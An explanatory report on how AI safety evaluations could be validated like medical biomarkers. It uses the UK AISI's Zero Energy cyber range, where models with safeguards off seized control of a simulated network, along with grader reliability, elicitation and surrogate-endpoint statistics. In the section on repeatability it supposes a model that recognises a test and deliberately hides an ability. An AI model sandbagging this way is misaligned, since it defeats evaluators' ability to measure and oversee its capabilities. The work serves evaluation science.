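| Model version and tools | The exact version, the software that lets it act, and its access to the internet | Applying the result to a product nobody tested |
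| Safeguards | Which protections were on or off | Confusing what a model can do with what the public can get it to do |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts, and limits on time and cost | Reading a failure as proof of inability |
| Assumed attacker or user | The person's skill, if anyone is involved, along with the starting access and the defences | Assuming that a different attacker would do equally well |
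| Decision supported | Who will decide what, and with which other evidence | Giving the score too much weight |
| Excluded uses | Claims and decisions that the result cannot support | Citing the test's official standing for something else |

Safeguards can change what a test result means. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A cyber range test with the safeguards off measures the model's underlying ability, which matters if someone steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak, but it does not measure what an ordinary customer could do. A developer deciding on a public release therefore needs tests with the safeguards on and with them off.

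The statement should also specify whether a result can justify adding controls, removing them, or both. A model may fail a task only because elicitation was weak, so a test might qualify as grounds for adding controls but not for removing them.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

A test that AISI reported in December 2026 shows how much these details matter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak route that the designers had planted for models to find.

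Each model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI gave it that objective and no further guidance, and kept it off the internet. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test differed from an attack on a real company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was responding to signs of an attack.
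- One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well with the simulation, and the latest software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumped compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

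The results were one-sided:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI regards the results as the models' minimum ability, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

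### Three contexts of use for one range

AISI has not proposed Zero Energy for qualification. The three statements below show what an applicant might write, starting with the least ambitious use.

**Comparing models**

Zero Energy measures whether a named model version, with its safeguards off, can gain control of one hardened simulated network from a stated starting position without human help. Evaluators may use the results to compare models tested under the same conditions and to choose models for closer study. The results do not show how a model would perform against a real company.

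The evidence supports this use. A comparison needs equal conditions more than realistic ones, so the setup error matters little as long as GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same extra access. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, though only modestly so on its smaller, separate tasks. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. The two evaluators agree on which model is stronger, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the test.

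Success rates on Zero Energy cannot rank the two Astra models, since both solved every run they completed, but the models still differ in time and cost. AISI would need harder ranges to keep comparing models as they improve. To compare developers, it would also have to run other companies' models under the same conditions, which it expects to do.

**Supporting a company's top cyber risk rating**

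A company may use a model's success on Zero Energy, together with other tests, to support rating the model Critical for cybersecurity, but it may not use a failure to support a lower rating. The results do not show what the public can do with the released model while its safeguards are on.

The evidence partly supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said its results were consistent with that view. Zero Energy fits quite well with the part of OpenAI's definition about novel attacks on hardened targets, because the models received only an objective and developed new techniques to reach it. But they attacked a single simulated target, and the extra access may have let them skip part of the attack.

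A model can also meet the definition by exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems, and a test on one simulated network cannot show that a model can do this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may conflict with AISI's result, or the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

In the FDA's terms, the consequence of a wrong rating is high, but the company can keep the test's influence moderate by also relying on other evidence. A mistaken Critical rating leads only to delays and unnecessary restrictions, while a missed one could put a dangerous model into wide use, so it is reasonable to accept Zero Energy as a reason for caution before the evidence is complete.

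Before qualifying the test for this use, a regulator would want AISI to correct the setup error and show similar results on several hardened networks, preferably designed by different teams. Evaluators would also need a shared definition of "hardened" and an agreed rule for how many successes count towards the rating. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test models starting both outside and inside it.

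**Predicting damage to defended networks**

> Zero Energy scores may be used to estimate how much damage attackers using a model would do to companies with active security teams.

The evidence does not support this use, because no security team was responding during the test and the test measured control of a network without estimating any damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

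GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, yet the two models scored almost the same on Irregular's evasion tasks (52% and 51%). Evasion matters a great deal when someone is watching the network. The results come from different tests, but they suggest that success on an unwatched network is a poor guide to success on a watched one.

The range could also understate the danger for some companies. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks. But his judgement relies on the NCSC's knowledge of real companies, which is not part of the score.

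To support a prediction of damage, AISI would need to add defenders who detect and respond to attacks, cloud services, and ordinary users. It would also need experiments with human attackers, tests with the safeguards on, and estimates of how often attackers would try and how much damage each break-in would do. It would then have to compare the predictions with real incidents.

AISI already knew about part of this gap. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as one weakness of the stand-alone hacking puzzles that the institute used before it built ranges. Zero Energy's automated security software partly fixes this weakness.

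### Common faults

A context of use can fail because its central term is too vague. "Cyber capability" might mean finding flaws, chaining attack steps together or avoiding detection, and Irregular's results show that a model can get better at finding flaws without getting better at avoiding detection. "Hardened" is similarly vague in the definition of a Critical model. Whoever writes a context of use can avoid this problem by describing the task and the target, and by using the broader term only where evidence links it to them.

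People can also widen claims unintentionally. Constantin and Engadget both reported in their headlines that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median was almost three times as long. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Astra models were far more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The Mythos result the magazine cited came from an earlier, weakly defended range, so the comparison goes beyond what Zero Energy measured. A company could make a more serious version of this mistake if it adopted a test to choose which models to study and later treated a low score as permission to release one.

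Results may not carry over to a new version of a model, even under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes how AISI ran two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on one of its earlier ranges. The older version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the newer one was better on that range. However, it also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. A company relying on the older version's results would not have known that the newer one could do this.

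The same question arises for GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. Anyone applying the result to the released model needs evidence that the two versions are alike in the relevant respects. The FDA draft recommends that companies monitor a model's performance and, after a change, repeat as much of the original testing as the size of the change and the risk of the use require. An AI safety test may also change. A score on the corrected version of Zero Energy will not be directly comparable with the December results unless AISI runs the Astra models again on that version.

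## Showing that a test gives repeatable results

Two laboratories that measure GLDH in the same blood sample should get nearly the same reading. Analytical validation of an AI safety test likewise requires results to agree within a stated margin when the same version of a model takes the test again, or when another team runs it with a different grader or different software. An applicant would set the margin before comparing results, and how wide it can be depends on the decision at stake. A margin of ten percentage points is narrow enough to separate the two models that Irregular scored at 39% and 17%, but too wide for a rule that tightens security once a model reaches 40%.

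The context of use also determines which differences count as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The software that supplies the tools and keeps track of the work is called a scaffold. For a company testing the product it is releasing, the scaffold is part of what is being tested. But a score that depends on the scaffold is a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know about the model itself, which customers or thieves could combine with other software. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, while rankings of the underlying models from the same results had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84.

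### Tasks, randomness and prompts

A test contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, so any score depends partly on which tasks were chosen. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, so one model can clearly beat another on a test even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions.

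Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by adding varied tasks. Before testing, they can use a power analysis to estimate how many tasks they need to detect a difference large enough to matter. They should report the number of tasks, where the tasks came from and which of the two accuracies their confidence interval describes. Repeating the same task does not replace adding new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate on that network is unlikely to be below about 78%, but those runs provide little evidence about other networks.

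A model's output also varies from run to run because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the company hosting the model groups requests. The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

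The remedy is to run each task several times and report the number of runs, the spread of the results and how they were combined. A model that solves a task in 30% of runs scores 30% on average, but has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Whether to add runs or tasks depends on whether results vary more between runs or between tasks. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently, but some of these questions were much harder for them than others. When they repeated a question about logical fallacies, their answers were less consistent. Extra runs would therefore help more with the fallacies, and extra questions would help more with the tables.

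Scores also vary with the wording and format of prompts. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a model trained on one chat format may do far worse in another, and that even spacing can shift scores considerably. Evaluators can try several reasonable wordings, then report the exact prompts and the range of scores. Using identical prompts for every model is not always the fairest choice. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to score every model by the same rules, but notes that a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do.

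### Software and elicitation

To see how much the scaffold matters, Hardy and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for one in which agents reproduce scientific results, where 1 means full agreement. These figures are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The plausible range for the web-browsing benchmark is almost 0 to 0.58.

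More tasks cannot fix this problem, as the formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(n × k))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to some models doing better on particular tasks, and S is the equivalent for scaffolds. R is the remaining variation, n is the number of tasks and k is the number of scaffolds. As n grows, T/n and R/(n × k) shrink towards zero, but S/k stays the same. So if M and S are equal, a test with one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. Two scaffolds raise the limit to 0.67 and four raise it to 0.8. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, an infinite number of tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.10.

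They also found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. On every benchmark, however, the scores themselves were substantially less reliable than the rankings, which matters for any rule that uses a fixed threshold.

An evaluator testing a claim about a model should use more than one scaffold and report the results for each. The hosting company can also affect results, because two companies may run the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on how much text it can process. Evaluators should name the host and check early results against published scores to catch a faulty setup.

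Teams may also differ in elicitation, with one spending far longer than another on improving prompts and tools. A team can get a misleading score if it tunes its methods on the same tasks it uses for the final score. The Network's guidance suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80% of the total, and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen until the end. With 100 tasks, that could leave only 25 for the final result. A 60% pass rate on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so a test meant for official use needs a much larger set or separate tasks for tuning. The report should list the settings the team tried and rejected, along with the limits on time, attempts and computing.

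### Human and AI graders

Some tests use a fixed rule to grade the output, such as whether a program passes a set of checks. Others need a person or an AI model to judge it. The percentage of answers on which graders agree can be misleading. If 95% of answers are failures, a grader that fails everything will agree with a careful human 95% of the time while recognising no successes. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be zero.

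*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. Automated methods agreed less well with human judgements, with a kappa of 0.57 for a single AI grader, 0.43 for a panel of three AI graders and 0.05 for a rule that searched for matching text. Adding AI graders therefore does not necessarily improve agreement with people.

Evaluators can check an AI grader by having people grade a representative sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, as well as how often the grader passes answers that should fail and how often it fails answers that should pass, because these errors push the score in opposite directions. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model can be released. Both thresholds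 are conventions that nobody has derived from the harm grading errors cause.

### A pass rate on 100 tasks

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, each run once. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 50% to 70%.

The evaluator then runs every task ten times, and the average stays at 60%. The variance of a single result is 0.24, of which we assume 0.14 comes from differences between tasks and 0.10 from randomness between runs. Ten runs reduce only the second part, so the standard error becomes √((0.14 + 0.10/10) / 100), or 3.9 points. For a claim about these 100 tasks alone, differences between tasks don't add to the error, so the standard error is 1 point.

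So far the calculation assumes that the grader makes no errors. Now suppose people check 200 answers, half successes and half failures, and find that the AI grader passes 20% of the failures and fails 5% of the successes. If these rates hold for all the tasks, the true pass rate p satisfies 0.60 = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p), so p is about 53%. The interval also widens, because 200 answers give only a rough estimate of the grader's error rates.

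| What the calculation counts | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task | 60% | 50–70% |
| Ten runs per task | 60% | 52–68% |
| Ten runs, for a claim about these 100 tasks only | 60% | 58–62% |
| Ten runs and grader error, for similar tasks | 53% | 42–65% |

If a company tightened security at a pass rate of 50%, the ten-run results would put the model clearly above that threshold before the evaluator accounted for the grader, but not afterwards. Even the last interval doesn't account for differences in prompts, scaffolds and elicitation.

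### Joint tests by government institutes

Laboratories usually check a blood test by measuring samples from the same batch and comparing the results. The Network's joint exercises come closest to this for AI. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first in 2024, a proof-of-concept pilot on a single model, according to *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which the group published under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, in which members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

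The third and largest exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In the cybersecurity strand, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on 40 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from Intercode. All three institutes began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings to see how the results changed.

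The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. (The report's closing summary names the wrong model here, contradicting its own analysis.) Doubling the limit on how much text each model could process added almost no successes, though according to the report, more capable models might benefit.

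Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt at each task would have given unstable results. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

More attempts did not help with faults in the test itself. One Intercode task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Both models failed another task in all ten attempts, apparently because the test environment could not reach a file on the internet. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. A stronger model might have worked around them, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do. Evaluators can find these faults by reading the records of failed attempts.

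The other strand tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes in other countries translated the tasks and graded the results. Two AI graders also judged each result. Depending on the language, one grader's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient, for instance passing an agent that had started a harmful task but stopped to ask a question. People also disagreed with each other, including about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data that identifies the patient.

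These exercises identified several causes of disagreement but did not show how closely laboratories agree. In the cyber strand, the institutes changed different settings after the shared baseline, and in the other strand, one institute ran the main tests. To support qualification, several teams would have to run the same test independently on the same version of a model, using only the written instructions, and check whether their scores differ by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

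### Guidance from the Network and NIST

The Network's best practice document, published in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Besides the practices above, it recommends numbering each version of a test, keeping complete records and starting with small trial runs. It lets evaluators choose the number of tasks and runs, and sets no limit on how far two teams' results may differ.

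The document does not cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, or the interpretation of results. It does not cover tests of agents either, although it says many of its practices apply to them. A cyber range such as Zero Energy therefore needs additional guidance, particularly on scaffolds and the test environment.

NIST has addressed similar topics in two documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed in March, and no final version appears to have been published. The statistical report by Keller and colleagues covers the analysis in more detail, using a model that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the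 method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

In July 2026 NIST also launched a programme to test models centrally. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST keeps the test data secret and applies the same measures and scoring to every participant. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Central testing makes scores easier to compare and prevents developers from training on the questions, but it cannot show whether another laboratory would get the same results.

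### Do errors compound?

Caban argues that errors at different stages of an agent test multiply, and proposes a formula for the upper limit on the test's overall validity. The formula multiplies three scores between 0 and 1, for the quality of the tasks, the realism of any simulated users and the quality of the grading. A test with scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would have an overall validity of at most 0.42, even though no single score is below 0.70.

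The result depends heavily on whether the errors overlap. Suppose the three numbers are the shares of tasks free of each kind of flaw. If the flaws occur independently, 42% of the tasks have none. If they all fall on the same tasks, 70% have none, well above the supposed limit. If they never overlap, 25% have none. Caban calls the formula a heuristic and acknowledges that it assumes independence, but expects shared biases to lower the true figure, for example when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the answers. But shared biases could also raise the figure, by making flaws fall on the same tasks.

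Multiplying the numbers is also questionable because they measure different things. Caban measures grading quality with an agreement statistic such as kappa. The grader in the worked example is wrong on about 12% of answers and has a kappa of about 0.76. Under the formula, that kappa would reduce the test's validity by nearly a quarter, though in practice the grader's errors raised the pass rate by seven points and widened the interval. Hardy and colleagues instead add up errors as separate variances, so an evaluator can see which ones more tasks or scaffolds would reduce.

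Caban has not shown compounding in a real test either. The paper applies the formula to four benchmarks but cannot calculate a total for any of them, because none has a suitable figure for the grading. Three use a fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare. The fourth uses an AI grader for part of the test, and nobody has published a comparison of that grader with human graders.

The paper's survey of published work is more useful. Of 55 papers on evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban and three AI models coded the papers separately and largely agreed on which measure each one used (0.83 on a scale similar to kappa). They agreed much less (0.55) on the broader finding that 80% of the papers used such measures wrongly, incompletely or not at all. Caban recommends at least 0.67 even for exploratory work. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different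 faults, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. Some of the 26 papers graded by fixed rules, so agreement between graders was meaningless and they needed to show instead that the rules were right.

### Repeatable but wrong

A fixed rule can give perfectly repeatable results that are wrong. Caban describes a rule that checks for the word "Paris" when the question asks for the capital of France. It will pass the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. In one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, and a second laboratory using the same tasks and rules would very likely get the same result.

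Repeatability limits how well a score can predict an outcome. If the random errors in a score are unrelated to the outcome, the correlation between score and outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.49 allows a correlation of at most 0.7. Even a perfectly reliable score could have zero correlation with the outcome. A model that recognises a test and hides an ability may do so in every run, giving a low score that any laboratory can reproduce.

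Ten laboratories could therefore get identical results on Zero Energy without learning how often attackers using the same model would break into real companies. Estimating that rate requires data on what happens outside the test.

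## Working out whether scores predict outcomes

Data from outside the test might show that a score and a harm are correlated, for example that attackers use high-scoring models in more real break-ins. But a regulator that relies on the score to approve a release or a new safeguard needs to know whether a change that lowers the score also lowers the harm. Medical statisticians have studied the equivalent question for decades, and a group of heart drugs shows why a correlation isn't enough to answer it.

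### The heart rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, patients with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than patients without them. Doctors expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The FDA approved three (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) because they suppressed the beats, without evidence on survival. According to the Institute of Medicine, more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them. Many researchers were so confident in the drugs that they thought giving trial patients a placebo would be unethical.

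The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats helped patients live longer. The investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to that drug or a placebo. They stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Later data showed a higher risk of death with moricizine too.

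Patients with fewer extra beats do tend to live longer, as originally observed. But that observation came from comparing different patients, and the approvals depended on what happens when a drug removes a patient's extra beats.

### Why correlation across patients is not enough

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two relationships that people often confuse. In individual-level surrogacy, patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. In trial-level surrogacy, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. They give three reasons why a surrogate can pass at the individual level and fail at the trial level:

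- **Other effects of the treatment.** A drug can improve the surrogate and also cause lethal side effects that the surrogate does not register.
- **Common causes.** A patient's general condition may affect both the surrogate and survival. The two then correlate even if changing one does nothing to the other.
- **Reactions to the surrogate.** Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor reading, which can even out survival between a treatment that improves the surrogate and one that does not.

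Some breast cancer patients, for example, receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them no cancer remains by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had less than half the rate of later relapse or death than the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet the treatments' effects on how often the cancer disappeared explained only about 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. The disappearance of the cancer before surgery is therefore useful for judging one patient's prospects but a poor basis for choosing between drugs.

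### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure counts as a surrogate if a test of whether treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true endpoint. In practice the surrogate must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four conditions for checking this:

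1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint.
4. For patients with the same surrogate reading, knowing which treatment they received does not improve a prediction of the true endpoint.

The fourth condition is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate, T the true endpoint and f the probability distribution. The condition fails if a drug suppresses extra heartbeats but kills patients by some other route.

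The conditions are hard to use. The second requires clear evidence that the treatment affects the true endpoint, but researchers usually want a surrogate because they lack that evidence. The fourth requires them to show that something has no effect, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none.

Both problems arose in two large ovarian cancer trials that compared the same pair of drug combinations. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. The two were very closely correlated in individual patients (0.94 after allowing for treatment). But the treatment's effect on survival narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), so the surrogate failed the second condition. The researchers also estimated that the surrogate explained 134% of that effect, which is impossible for a true proportion.

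### Comparing effects across many trials

In the same 2000 paper, Buyse and colleagues proposed treating each trial as one data point. Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint within each trial. They then examine how closely the pairs of effects line up across trials. In its simplest form, the trial-level R² is:

R² = C² / (V<sub>S</sub> × V<sub>T</sub>)

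V<sub>S</sub> and V<sub>T</sub> are the variances of the effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint, and C is their covariance. An R² of 1 means that effects on the surrogate perfectly predict effects on the true endpoint, and an R² of 0 means that they don't help in a straight-line prediction. Variety among the trials is useful because a relationship that holds across different patients and treatments is more likely to hold in the next trial.

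Blood pressure is a measurement that predicts outcomes well. The Institute of Medicine describes an analysis of 147 randomised trials in which, with minor exceptions, different classes of drugs prevented similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes for the same reduction in blood pressure. Even so, one large trial dropped a blood-pressure drug because patients taking it had twice the heart failure risk of patients taking a diuretic.

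This method needs many trials. Four ovarian cancer trials were too few, so Buyse and colleagues divided the two larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 units. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, gives ten trials as the minimum. Its researchers had only two, which they split into 28 regional groups. Splitting trials creates more data points but does not add new treatments.

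No single value of R² is enough for every purpose. According to *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials*, the German health assessment institute IQWiG bases its cut-offs on the confidence interval rather than the estimate. It rates the association as high if the lower limit is at least 0.72 and low if the upper limit is at most 0.49. Anything else is medium, which means the surrogate's validity remains unclear. The table shows how these cut-offs classify the cancer results that Buyse and colleagues collected in their 2022 review.

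| Surrogate and true endpoint | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, for relapse or death (breast cancer) | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) | Low |
| Time without relapse, for survival (HER2-positive breast cancer) | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Medium |
| Time to progression or death, for survival (bowel cancer, earlier trials) | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | High |
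| The same pair (bowel cancer, later trials) | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Medium |

The two bowel cancer results show that a surrogate can become less predictive over time. In the earlier period, patients whose cancer progressed had few other treatments, so delaying progression usually meant longer survival. Once better follow-up treatments arrived, survival depended more on what happened after progression. A test of AI models could similarly become less predictive if companies improved their defences or attackers changed their methods.

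Statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect to work out how large an improvement a company needs, which R² does not measure. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, defines this threshold as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint. The weaker the relationship between the two, the higher the threshold, which can exceed any effect a real treatment achieves.

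Medical authorities do not always insist on this kind of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA carried out for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2024) examined 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. Companies supported 11 of them with evidence from randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and gave no evidence for the other 7.

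### Schultzberg's four levels of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. The paper, published in October by a researcher at Spotify, is about teams that constantly make small changes, such as rewording a prompt or swapping one model for another. A team can score each change on a set of test tasks or run an A/B test, a live trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version. Live trials take time, so the team wants to know which changes it can release on the test score alone.

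In this setting each change plays the part of a clinical trial. It has one effect on the test score and another on what users do. Schultzberg distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a test is valid:

| Level | Unit of comparison | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One answer from the model | An AI grader agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | One model | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
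| Unit | One user within a live trial | Score and outcome measured for the same user |
| Trial | One change to the product | Effects of many past changes on both score and outcome |

Most validation of AI tests, including checks of AI graders against human judgments, belongs to the first two levels. A release decision depends on trial-level evidence, and Schultzberg proves that even perfect unit-level surrogacy cannot replace it.

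The proof uses an invented case in which each change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome for users only through the score. Prentice's conditions therefore hold within every live trial. But a higher score helps users after half of the changes and harms them after the other half, and the total effect is +1 or −1 regardless of how much the score rose. A team that sees a gain of 2 points still has a 50% chance of harming its users.

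Conversely, a score can fail Prentice's fourth condition and still perfectly predict the average effect of each change on the outcome. This happens when every change has exactly the same average effect on the score as on the outcome, but each user's score is a noisy measurement. Knowing which version a user received then improves the prediction of that user's outcome, which violates the condition.

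### Removing noise from past results

To estimate the trial-level relationship, a team needs a record of past changes that includes each change's effect on the test score and on the outcome. Both effects are estimates, and the errors in them make the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent. The test checks whether the agent's replies resolve a customer's problem correctly, and the outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a person.

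The true R² in the example is 0.6. The true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so the reliability of the score effects is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. A team that ignored these errors would find an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might give up on a useful test.

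The remedy is to subtract the error variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. However, the correction assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may not be true if a team calculates both from the same user sessions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98.

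Past records can also mislead if the team ran live trials only on changes that had already passed an informal check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this kind of selection made an R² of 0.6 look like 1.

### Release, reject or run a live trial

Under Schultzberg's rule, a team uses the corrected relationship to predict a new change's effect on users. The team releases the change if the probability that it has no benefit or does harm is at most a chosen limit, such as 10%. It rejects the change if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%. Otherwise, it runs a live trial.

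In the support example, a score gain of 2.94 percentage points predicts a gain of about 0.28 points in resolved problems, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The chance that the true effect is zero or negative is therefore 10%, so the threshold for release is a gain of 2.94 points. This threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect that uses a limit on risk instead of statistical significance. The threshold for rejection is a fall of 3.02 points.

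| True R² | Score gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Sent to a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
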